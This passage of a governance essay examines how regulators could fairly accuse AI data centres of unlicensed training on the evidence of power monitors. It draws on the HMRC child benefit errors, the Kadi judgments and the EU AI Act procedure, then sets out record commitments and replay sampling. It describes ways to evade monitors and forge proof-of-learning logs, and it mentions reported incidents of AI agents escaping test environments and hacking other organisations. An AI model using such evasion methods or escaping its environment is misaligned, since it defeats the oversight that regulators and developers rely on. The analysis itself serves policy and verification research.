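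### Child benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants must normally live in the UK. In 2025 it used Home Office travel data to look for parents who had moved abroad. The data came mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they included passengers who had cancelled their trips. They also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could seem never to have returned.

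The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs that the parent still had a job in the UK. This payroll check removed 12% of the matches, and 61% of the parents HMRC then investigated were ineligible. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

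HMRC stopped each parent's payments as soon as it opened a case. Its letter then gave the parent a month to prove they lived in the UK, and asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Parents who had travelled to most of Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. If a parent did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

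HMRC opened 23,794 of these cases before it paused in October. The head of HMRC reported the latest results to Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter (Marks, 2026). In about 23,700 closed cases, about 14,400 parents (61%) were eligible and 9,300 were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 parents (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out but return through Ireland, crossing the land border, where no airline records them. The travel records were therefore misleading, as monitoring data are when a data centre's lawful work resembles training.

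Neither total is exact. The 9,300 ineligible cases include parents who never replied. There may be many of them, because the number of ineligible cases jumped from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February. It has since fallen slightly as some parents persuaded HMRC to reconsider. The eligible total may be too high because, from the autumn, HMRC let parents confirm their residence by telephone without documents.

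HMRC told the auditors that its staff, rather than software, had decided to open cases and suspend payments. Most of the suspensions were still wrong, apparently because the staff had little evidence beyond the travel match. When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check, it restored 5,327 payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each.

Since March 2026 parents have had a month to reply before payments stop, and HMRC again checks payroll records first. By late July it had closed about 650 cases under the new procedure. Slightly more than half of the parents were eligible, so the matches are still wrong about half the time, but an eligible parent who replies promptly should now keep the money while HMRC investigates.

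### From mismatch to penalty

In all four programmes, the agency found two records that did not match and treated the mismatch as proof. Three of them then told the accused too little to answer the accusation. Michigan did not tell them the reason for its suspicion, Australia did not tell them the method it would use, and the Post Office did not tell them about known faults in its software. HMRC did tell parents what it suspected, but demanded so much paperwork that many struggled to respond. The penalty followed once a deadline passed, except at HMRC, where the penalty came first. The burden of proof moved to the accused without any legislature having to rewrite it, because the agency could act when they did not answer.

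A regulator of AI could easily repeat the pattern. For example, an operator might have declared that its chips only answer users' queries, but their power readings look like training. The regulator writes that "monitoring has identified unlicensed training" and allows 14 days for a reply. The letter doesn't give the dates of the alleged training, so the operator can't look up what it was running.

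### A specimen notice

The notice below is for an invented data centre under an invented rule modelled on the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Its error figures come from the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues and the worked example of 1,000 monitored sites.

> To Northfield Compute, operator of the Northfield data centre, 2 April 2027: The Inspectorate suspects that you trained an AI model at Northfield between 9 and 11 March 2027 in breach of Article 6(2), which bars a site registered for inference from carrying out a training run above 10^22 FLOP without approval. It has not decided that you did, and it will impose no penalty before considering your reply. Its only evidence is readings from the sealed power meter at your grid connection, which do not show how many operations your chips performed. The attached file contains all the readings for March and the monitor's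 score for each five-minute window. Version 2.3 of the power monitor raised alarms on 9 and 11 March, and its alarm threshold has not changed since January. The Inspectorate has kept this version and its reference data, and will re-run the test in front of you if you ask. The monitor raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without training (0.15%; the true rate probably lies between 0.05% and 0.44%), but nobody has yet measured the rate at real sites. The Inspectorate estimates that about one alarm in four is correct. The monitor can mistake lawful work for training, including non-AI programs that repeat about once a second and inference with requests at regular intervals. Maria Lind, a power engineer who did not help to build the monitor, repeated the test on 22 March and got the same result. She compared your readings with those of known lawful loads and found no match, but she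 has not seen your job records. You can answer the suspicion with job records that account for your chips on 9 and 11 March, a demonstration that lawful work at your site produces the same readings, or evidence that the run had approval or stayed below the limit. You may send other evidence instead. You have 30 days from receiving this notice to reply, and you may ask for 30 more. If you do not reply, the Inspectorate will try to reach you by another route and may then inspect the site, but it will not treat silence as an admission.

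A regulator would most want to drop the estimate that one alarm in four is correct, because it weakens the case. That estimate is also the most useful to a judge, who might otherwise read a 0.15% error rate as near certainty of guilt. Someone outside the agency should check these figures. HMRC found recording errors in its own early results and had to correct them, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

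Such a notice could help a guilty operator, who would learn which lawful workloads resemble training and could claim to have been running one. The demand for a demonstration limits this, because the operator would have to reproduce the same readings with the lawful program while an inspector watched. A guilty operator could also destroy records once the notice arrived, so the regulator would need an order to preserve them that took effect at the same moment. The 30-day deadline is only a plausible figure, and EU law has its own time limits and rules on file access for AI companies.

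### Who should carry the burden

In a dispute about AI training, the accused would usually hold the records that matter, whereas in the Horizon cases the accuser held them. This is the best argument for making the accused prove its innocence. The operator knows what its chips were doing and can easily log it, while the regulator sees only a power trace. If the regulator had to prove everything, an operator that broke the limits would be safest keeping no logs. Tax law already expects people to keep receipts for what they claim. The MIRI draft goes further and would have owners switch off chips when inspectors cannot verify compliance.

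The best argument against making operators disprove a monitor's flags is that an inspectorate that didn't bear the consequences of its mistakes would have little reason to improve the monitor. Because it was short of experienced staff, HMRC dropped a check that would have cleared more than a fifth of its cases, and parents bore the consequences. An innocent operator might also have to reveal every job it ran in a given month to prove that none of them was unlawful training.

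How much silence or missing records should count against the accused depends on how often honest parties fail to answer. In the example of 1,000 sites, a flag is 26% likely to be true. If 90% of guilty operators and 10% of honest ones cannot produce proper logs, missing logs raise the probability of guilt from 26% to 76%. If 30% of honest operators cannot produce proper logs, it rises only to 51%. If honest and guilty operators fail equally often, it stays at 26%. Michigan's questionnaires were close to that last case, since people who never opened their online accounts would have missed them whether or not they had cheated.

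This suggests dividing the burden. The regulator should first have to show that its monitor is reliable, that the flag can be reproduced, and that a competent person has looked for innocent explanations. The operator should then have to produce only the records that the rules had already required it to keep. If it can't, the regulator can punish it for breaking the record-keeping rule and inspect the site, but would still have to prove unlawful training before punishing it for that.

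A penalty for missing logs would not deter operators who would rather accept it than be caught training. It would have to be severe enough to deter them, and an honest operator whose logging system had crashed would then face the same penalty.

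## Access to the evidence

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the EU's procedure for fining providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, including how much of the evidence an accused company may see. No company has yet been through the procedure, so anyone judging it has to rely on the text and on the record of older systems that use secret evidence.

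### Before the findings

A case will usually begin with a request for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers, but these requirements do not oblige the Commission to explain what it suspects.

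If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself. It may demand the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the servers, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. A provider may object that an expert lacks independence, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the provider proves it "manifestly and unequivocally". The Commission can also restrict a model by interim measure at this stage, when the company has no right to see the file.

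The first formal cases may open in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans proceedings against both companies over incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission's latest questions also cover reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so these cases would test the rules on file access, but not on evidence from a monitor.

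### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

A company first reads the case against it in the preliminary findings, the written statement that the Commission must send before it can impose a fine. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 101*), the Commission must also give the company an opportunity to be heard. Under the Regulation, the company replies in writing and has at least 21 days to do so. The draft had allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. EU competition law gives companies at least four weeks, and an oral hearing if they ask for one. The AI rules do not provide for oral hearings.

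The reply may be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count toward this limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a company could attach its job logs and an expert's re-analysis of the power readings. Fifty pages of argument is probably enough for a dispute about a meter. The deadline is the tighter limit, because the company can ask for the file only after the findings arrive, and the Regulation does not pause the deadline while the two sides arrange access.

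Once the Commission settles the terms on which advisers may read the file, the advisers have one week to ask for versions of further documents that they can show to their client. If settling the terms takes a week and the advisers use their full week, a company with the minimum 21 days has one week left to finish its reply. It may request an extension before the deadline. The Commission decides based on how well the company has justified the request and whether a delay would harm the investigation. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

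### Who may read the file

The company receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. The Commission gives the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts all the documents in its file without redactions, provided that they are named in advance, are not its employees and agree not to pass on what they read. They may have to read some of the documents at the Commission's offices.

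In exceptional cases, Article 8(4) allows the Commission to withhold or redact a document if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. Article 8(11) may be more important. It allows the Commission to provide redacted documents instead of full access "in order to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden". A file containing months of meter readings and a vendor's software would be burdensome, so this exception might apply in the cases where experts most need the originals.

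Outside access also separates the people who can read the evidence from those who can explain it. An expert might find a strange pattern in the readings at 1:40 a.m. on 9 March and need to ask an engineer at the company what was running, but the question could reveal a confidential document. To reduce this problem, the company can give its experts all its job records for the period in question before they open the file, so that they can compare the two without asking an engineer. The company gives up some privacy by doing this, and the records won't help when only an engineer remembers the answer.

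### Tests that leave the company no record

Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported this power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He argued that a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. This is a strong reason, since a company facing a fine has a clear incentive to make its model behave well during the tests.

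The difficulty comes later, when the provider wants to dispute the result. If the preliminary findings state that a model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 6 of 200 attempts, the provider would need the exact prompts, the model version and the settings. It would also need to know whether the testers had changed the system's internal state, as the Regulation permits. Without its own log, the provider cannot tell whether the model is dangerous as sold or only after the testers altered it.

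Secrecy is needed only while the tests are running. The Commission could keep a complete log and send the provider a cryptographic hash of it each day. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. When the Commission later disclosed the log, the provider could use the hashes to check that it was the original. The Regulation does not require such a log, but EU judges might. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million competition fine against the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper notes of its meetings with other companies.

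### Whether a monitor's records are internal documents

Article 8(5) excludes internal documents of the Commission, its advisory bodies and national authorities from the right to see the file. The Regulation does not define "internal documents". Officials' drafts and memos plainly qualify. When the Commission operates the monitor itself, it is less clear whether the term covers the monitor's score, the settings it ran with, or the alarms it raised at other sites.

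If it does, the company would be worse off when the Commission builds its own monitor than when it buys one. A vendor's documents would come under Article 8(4), so the Commission would have to weigh the harm disclosure would do to the vendor against the company's need for the documents in its defence, and could withhold them only in exceptional cases. The Commission could withhold its own records without having to weigh those interests.

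Two arguments favour disclosing the monitor's result. The company must receive any document that the preliminary findings mention, and a finding based on a monitor could hardly avoid mentioning the result. Under the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases, a study commissioned for a case is accessible, together with its methodology, and a monitor's report is more like a study than a memo. But these arguments cover only the flag that the Commission relies on, and the company would also want to see the flags that officials dismissed. If the monitor had raised 40 alarms that month and officials had rejected 39 as obvious errors, the records of those 39 would look much more like internal working papers.

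### Review by the EU courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the AI Act, according to the Act's recitals as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under Article 101, reproduced on the same site, the Court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them, so a company that appeals risks a larger fine.

A company that is refused a document will probably have to wait for the final decision before it can challenge the refusal in court. In competition cases, the EU courts have held that a refusal of access is only a step towards that decision and that the accused must challenge the two together. A party whose business secrets the Commission plans to disclose can go to court at once, because disclosure can't be undone. If judges apply the same approach to AI cases, a monitor's vendor could go to court to keep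 its method secret before the fine, while the accused could complain about missing evidence only afterwards. By then it might have spent months defending itself without the document.

### The draft for AI systems

On 12 October 2026, the Commission published parallel draft rules for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. Operators would see the file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

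*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, broadly supports the proposed safeguards for file access. It asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. In the institute's earlier comments on the model rules, Uuk warned that fear of retaliation could stop firms from complaining about a company whose model they build products on, since their whole business may depend on that company. He wanted the Commission to keep a complainant's identity confidential by default. The final Regulation does not explicitly require this, though a complainant could ask the Commission to treat its name as confidential information.

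Withholding a complainant's identity disadvantages the accused, particularly if the complaint led the Commission to point a monitor at them. A rival or a dismissed employee could have planted the evidence the monitor found, and the accused can't raise that possibility without knowing who complained.

### Three secrets in conflict

Full disclosure of the evidence would expose several parties' secrets. The accused wants to protect its model and code, which a competitor could run or copy without paying for the training. The regulator or its vendor wants to protect the monitor's detection method, because an operator who knows it can try to evade it. A state may have reported the site based on an informant or an intercepted message, and revealing that source could end an intelligence operation or endanger someone.

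The accused's own secrets are the easiest to handle, because inspectors and experts can sign confidentiality agreements and others rarely need to see the information. It could still be stolen, and a company would worry more about a treaty body staffed by rival states than about the Commission.

Some detection methods need more secrecy than others. Kimpson and colleagues published theirs in full, but anyone trying to evade it would still have to waste computing work to hide the rhythm of training. A monitor that matched code against a list of suspicious phrases would be useless once the list leaked. A regulator that prefers monitors that stay hard to evade after publication can disclose more without weakening enforcement.

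Sometimes a regulator can prove its case without relying on intelligence. If an informant's tip only prompted the regulator to check a meter, and the readings prove the breach, nobody has to defend the tip. But a regulator may also argue that its flag is more likely to be true because it already had reason to suspect the site. In the worked example of 1,000 data centres, only 26% of flags were true, and a good tip would raise that figure considerably. A regulator that uses the tip this way is using it as evidence, so the accused needs some way to test it.

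### Kadi and the UN sanctions list

Courts have faced similar conflicts over the UN's list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida, which now also covers Islamic State. A committee of the Security Council's fifteen members decides who goes on the list, and a state that proposes a name may withhold the intelligence behind its proposal. Every UN member must then freeze the assets of those listed.

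Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets within days. He received no evidence and had no hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, holding that the EU had to respect his rights of defence even when carrying out a Security Council decision. The EU did not have to warn him in advance, since he could then have moved the money, but it had to tell him the grounds afterwards so that he could answer them and a court could review them. The Court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

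The Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of reasons, took his comments and kept him on its list. In 2013 the Court ruled against the EU institutions again. It held that the authority must prove its reasons, that the accused need not disprove them, and that at least one reason must rest on a sufficiently solid factual basis. The judges decide whether the authority has good security grounds for withholding evidence. If it does, the court can accept a summary and take into account how far the secrecy weakens the evidence. Otherwise, the court considers only what the accused has seen.

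When the Court applied these rules to Kadi, none of the allegations against him stood. It found one, that he owned firms in Albania that had passed money to extremists, too vague to answer because it named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The other allegations were specific enough, but no one had given the Court any evidence for them. A letter that accused an AI company of unlicensed training but gave no dates would leave the company unable to answer, as Kadi was over the Albanian firms.

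Kadi took almost twelve years to win. The judgments bind EU institutions, but a treaty coalition led by the United States and China could ignore them. An accused company might still use them to challenge EU measures that carried out the coalition's decisions.

### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for this list in December 2009, a year after the first Kadi judgment. The Ombudsperson collects information from states, meets the person who wants to come off the list, and reports to the committee on whether the information provides "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This usually takes six to ten months. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee rejects it by consensus or a member refers the matter to the Security Council. Before that, a single member could keep a name on the list.

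The Ombudsperson cannot compel a state to share intelligence. Some states have agreed to share classified material, and others give only general statements. Because the Ombudsperson judges only the information received, a state that shares too little risks having the listing removed. This gives the accusing state an incentive to share evidence, which a duty to disclose would not create on its own.

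By the early 2020s the office had completed about 90 petitions, roughly two-thirds of which ended with a removal. The committee is not publicly known to have rejected a recommendation to delist. Kadi came off the UN list through this process in October 2012, nine months before his second victory in court. The removal rate doesn't show that two-thirds of listings were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition. The Ombudsperson also asks whether the listing is justified now, so someone who has since cut ties with al-Qaida may succeed even if the original listing was correct.

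The Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN procedure, even after these improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The person concerned never sees the Ombudsperson's full report, and political representatives can still overrule it. A similar office for AI limits would be most useful where no court has jurisdiction, but it would work badly if the states holding the evidence did not trust the reviewer enough to share it.

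### Cleared advocates and summaries

Some courts allow a security-cleared lawyer to see evidence that the accused cannot. The United Kingdom introduced these lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. The advocate represents the person's interests in closed hearings, argues for more disclosure and challenges the secret evidence. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot speak to the person about the case without permission, so can't ask them for an innocent explanation.

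The European Court of Human Rights examined this arrangement in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009) and found it adequate only where the accused knew enough of the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A few months later the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that the government must disclose that minimum even if the case then collapsed. The government later revoked some orders rather than disclose more.

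A summary of secret evidence has to contain whatever would let an innocent person rebut it. For a suspected training run, this probably means the alleged site, dates and size. The summary could leave out the informant's name and the satellite that took the picture. Sometimes the details needed for a defence identify the source, for example when only one employee knew about a job. The regulator then has to choose between protecting the source and pursuing the case. Intelligence about a state's own facilities is even harder to disclose safely, because the accused government may be looking for the informant.

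The EU's outside experts are in a better position than special advocates because the Regulation does not cut off all contact with the client, but they still can't discuss what they have read. A company that only its own engineers could clear gains little from an expert who isn't allowed to describe the problem to them.

### What to disclose about a monitor

A company accused on a monitor's evidence needs to know how the monitor performed in tests, which version raised the flag and what inputs it used. It also needs someone on its side who can rerun the monitor. The test record must cover work like the company's. A cloud provider that serves many users at once could learn little from Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate, because their test set left out such traffic. The inputs include the readings and whatever the monitor compared them with. Kimpson's reference recordings contained no idle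 time, and nobody could have found that gap from the score.

Running the same version of the monitor on the same readings should reproduce the flag. If it doesn't, something in the chain of evidence is wrong. But when an AI model reads code and gives an opinion, its answer may vary between runs even if nothing is wrong, so experts should repeat the test many times. If the model classifies a student's program as banned research in 11 runs out of 20, a regulator that reports only one run as a finding would hide the fact that the results were almost evenly split.

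Some evidence needs more protection than the rest. The following division would keep most of a detection method secret while giving the company what it needs to challenge the finding.

| Evidence | Who should see it | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the accused's site | The company | Faulty meter, wrong date, data from another site |
| Score, threshold and software version | The company | A threshold or version that changed before the flag |
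| Test record, including the workloads tested | The company | No tests on work like its own |
| Reference recordings and catalogue of lawful loads | Outside experts | Missing types of lawful work |
| Source code and trained classifier | Outside experts, on the regulator's premises | Software faults, or a flag that nobody can reproduce |
| Intelligence that prompted the check | A cleared advocate and the court | A malicious or mistaken tip |

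Telling a company its score and the threshold helps an operator who plans to cheat, because it shows how much lower the next run must score to avoid being flagged. I would accept that risk for a physical monitor that is hard to evade.

### Why an explanation of the score may not suffice

Regulators may explain the score instead of giving access to the monitor. The most common kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which describes the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "there would have been no alarm if the power swings had been 20% weaker". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes this from recourse, which tells people how to get a better decision next time. Counterfactuals suit recourse,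 but they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or computation behind a past decision.

Explaining what would have avoided an alarm could help guilty operators more than innocent ones. A dishonest operator who learns that weaker power swings would have avoided it knows how to hide the next training run, but the same information doesn't show an honest operator whether the meter was faulty.

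*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a decision can be correct. A monitor flags a site when its trained model, using the recorded readings, estimates a probability of breach above a set threshold. The flag is "epistemically" correct if the true probability of a breach, given the true readings, also exceeds that threshold. It is "normatively" correct only if the site actually broke the rule. The paper shows that counterfactuals and other standard explanations, even combined with sound human intuition, can reveal that the model errs somewhere near the case in question but can't establish that this particular decision is wrong.

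Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse its decision by its own standards. The first is wrong input, such as readings from a neighbouring building. The second is conflict between equally well-supported models. If a regulator could have chosen any of ten equally accurate classifiers and four of them clear the site, the flag depends partly on an arbitrary choice. An accused company could search until it found a classifier that cleared it, so the regulator should choose the set of models before anyone knows their results. The third is evidence that the monitor never considered and that overrides its result.

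They also argue that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives individuals rights to such evidence. That may help a researcher, but a company accused over its power readings would have to rely on the AI Act's procedure, because the GDPR protects people's personal data.

Huang and Grote suggest letting the accused put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. With a monitor, this would let a company see whether its ordinary workload sets off the alarm. The limit matters because the answers also reveal how the monitor works. Someone who varies one quantity in invented readings can halve the range containing the threshold with each yes-or-no answer, so ten questions would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. If outside experts asked the questions, or if the monitor accepted only readings recorded at the site while an inspector watched, the company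 could test its defence without working out the threshold.

Even unlimited questioning of the monitor would not clear an operator whose lawful work resembles training. Every classifier that Kimpson and colleagues tried mistook such work for training nearly every time, so comparing models would have exposed almost no disagreement. The readings themselves were accurate. The flag might even be a reasonable conclusion from the power trace alone, because most sites with that trace could really be training. The operator needs evidence from outside the monitor, and most of it will be in the operator's own records.

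## How a developer can show that an alarm was false

An operator that answers a flag with its own records needs to have committed to them regularly before the alarm, because otherwise it could have written them after the notice arrived. After the flag, a verifier re-runs part of the recorded work to check whether the records are true. The operator then shows that this work left too little computing capacity for the alleged run.

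### Fixing the records in advance

While its chips are running, the operator saves its code, data, settings and checkpoints (copies of a model's weights partway through training). It sends the regulator a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. To avoid sending millions of hashes, the operator can hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root. To prove later that the root covers one record out of a million, the operator reveals that record and 20 hashes.

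An operator facing a flag needs to have committed to its records before the flag was raised. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, the trainer posts its roots before the checkers draw their sample, so it can't alter a record once it knows which ones they will open. Similarly, if Northfield, the invented data centre in the specimen notice, had sent a root every midnight, it could not have rewritten its 9 March job records on 2 April.

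The operator's own software still writes these records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would hash all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The regulator would receive only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator the same stream, so it could check every hash and keep a copy. The device is still only a design, but the researchers think a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

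A hash commitment proves that a record has not changed since the operator committed to it. The record could have been false from the start, so someone still has to check the work it describes.

### Re-running a random sample

The verifier picks segments at random, for instance the training between one checkpoint and the next. For each segment, the operator hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the code, and the verifier checks them against the hashes. A computer that both sides trust reruns the segment and compares the result with the checkpoint the operator recorded.

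If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of segments are false and a checker samples 60 at random, the probability of sampling at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly affects this probability, provided it is much larger than the sample.

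If all 60 samples match, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the records are false. Whether this clears the operator depends on how much computation 5% represents. At a site that performed 10^24 FLOP in the period, 5% is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the draft treaty's approval threshold. To get below the threshold with the same confidence, the verifier would have to show that less than 1% of the records are false, which takes 299 matching samples.

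*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The trusted computer is an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into or alter. Large models don't fit inside an enclave, so the software divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few training steps, and stores only the values at each block's edges. The output of one block is the input of the next, so the checks on successive blocks link together.

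The recording added 11–36% to the training time of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and took up 131–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Re-running a block in the enclave took between 21 seconds and two minutes. If a regulator required such records, every operator would need the extra training time and storage, including the many that are never flagged.

### When an honest run does not reproduce

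An honest operator's record can also fail the comparison. If 1% of its segments did not reproduce, a sample of 60 would contain at least one mismatch 45% of the time, so a rule that treated any mismatch as falsification would wrongly accuse almost half of such operators.

Mismatches arise because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order varies with the chip, the software and the number of queries the chip processes at once. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results when these conditions stay the same. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program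 that runs on ordinary processors and predicts how four Nvidia chip models round. In one test, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly.

To be able to show that an alarm was false, the operator must record the chip model, the exact weights, how it split the model across chips, the software versions, and the number of queries in every batch. A gap in these records could look like tampering. In Cankaya's tests, moving between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

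Checking takes comparatively little computing power. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 samples a day would need about three server processors, or at least 30 after allowing for the extra work of imitating the chips. That many samples would give a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1% of records were misreported.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids the rounding problem, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends it as the simplest way to make inference repeatable. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that gives identical results on a CPU and a GPU. Its speed tests compare the software only with a slow version of itself, so they don't measure how much speed a commercial operator would lose by switching.

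Exact replay of training is less advanced. Some routines for training's backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, add numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic replacements exist, but Cankaya did not test them. Jin and colleagues instead accept small numerical differences, and their fine-tuning records stayed well within the tolerance. But for inference in a common 16-bit number format, the differences between honest runs were large enough to hide cheating, so they had to use a more precise format.

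### How proof of learning failed

Proof of learning, the first well-known scheme of this kind, was weak partly because it tolerated small errors. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The trainer periodically records its weights and which data it used, and a checker replays segments of the training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The scheme depended on a forged log taking at least as much computation as real training.

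In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that forging a training history could take less computation than real training. The forger starts with a finished model, invents earlier checkpoints, and constructs artificial data that moves the weights from one checkpoint to the next closely enough to pass verification. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper by Congyu Fang and colleagues, some of whom had helped invent proof-of-learning, included an attack that divided a forged history into steps so small that each error fell within the tolerance.

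*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two more ways to forge a training log. A forger can join pieces of different training runs, so that only the joins are false. If a log of 10,000 segments has one false join, checking 60 random segments will find it 0.6% of the time. It works better to run a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The forger can also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, so the verifier has to inspect the code as well as run it.

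The most promising countermeasure against forged logs requires the trainer to start from verifiably random weights and use its data in a verifiably random order, so that a forger cannot arrange the data. Researchers have tested this only to a limited extent, and it would cause problems for some honest developers. Some deliberately order their data from easy to hard, and others train on data that the model generates during training, which nobody can shuffle in advance. These developers would need another way to show that their logs are real.

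### Accounting for the remaining hours

Re-running the recorded work shows that it happened, but the accusation is usually about work missing from the records. To answer it, the operator has to account for its compute, and whether this succeeds depends on the margins of error.

Suppose Northfield has 200 H100-equivalents, which provide 14,400 chip-hours over the three days in the notice. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run at the threshold of 10^22 FLOP needs about 2,800 chip-hours. Northfield's records account for 13,900 chip-hours, which leaves 500 unexplained. The estimate of how long the recorded jobs should have taken may be wrong by 10%, or 1,390 chip-hours, so the gap is within the margin of error. Even if the estimate is 10% too high, only 1,890 chip-hours would be unexplained, enough for 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about two-thirds of the threshold.

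A site with 1,000 chips and records of the same quality couldn't clear itself this way, because its gap could be as large as 9,450 chip-hours, enough for a run more than three times the threshold. A large operator therefore needs more accurate records than a small one to answer the same accusation.

A wrong estimate of how long a job should take can also cause false suspicion. Chips can run at under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work and the engineering. A verifier will assume that declared work ran efficiently, because otherwise a cheat could declare slow jobs and use the spare time for other work. But if the verifier assumes 50% of peak and an honest operator managed only 35%, the records account for just 70% of the hours the operator used. At the 200-chip site, 4,320 chip-hours would then be missing, more than the alleged run needs. *Verifying International Agreements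 on AI* suggests helping honest operators to reach the assumed efficiency. After a flag, it would be fairer to time the operator's actual code on the same kind of chip, because improving efficiency now wouldn't account for the hours missing in March.

A dishonest operator can pad its accounts of computing use by declaring the same job twice or adding useless calculations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of cryptographic proofs and the hardware that speeds them up, describes a subtler method. A provider picks weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one, and a proof of correct inference still passes. The provider could then claim the computing hours the large model would need and use most of them for something else.

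Power readings offer a second check. In principle, the number of operations is

operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The energy a chip uses per operation varies with temperature, clock speed and the type of arithmetic, so power readings are better for confirming that chips were idle than for counting operations. Suppose Northfield says that half its chips did nothing for the three days. If each chip, including its share of the building's power use, draws 1.3 kilowatts when busy and 0.3 when idle, the site should have used about 11,500 kilowatt-hours. A run of 10^22 FLOP on the idle chips would have added about 2,800, or 24%, which is hard to miss even with a 5% margin of error. But a secret run that replaced declared work would barely change the reading, so the operator can't rely on the meter alone.

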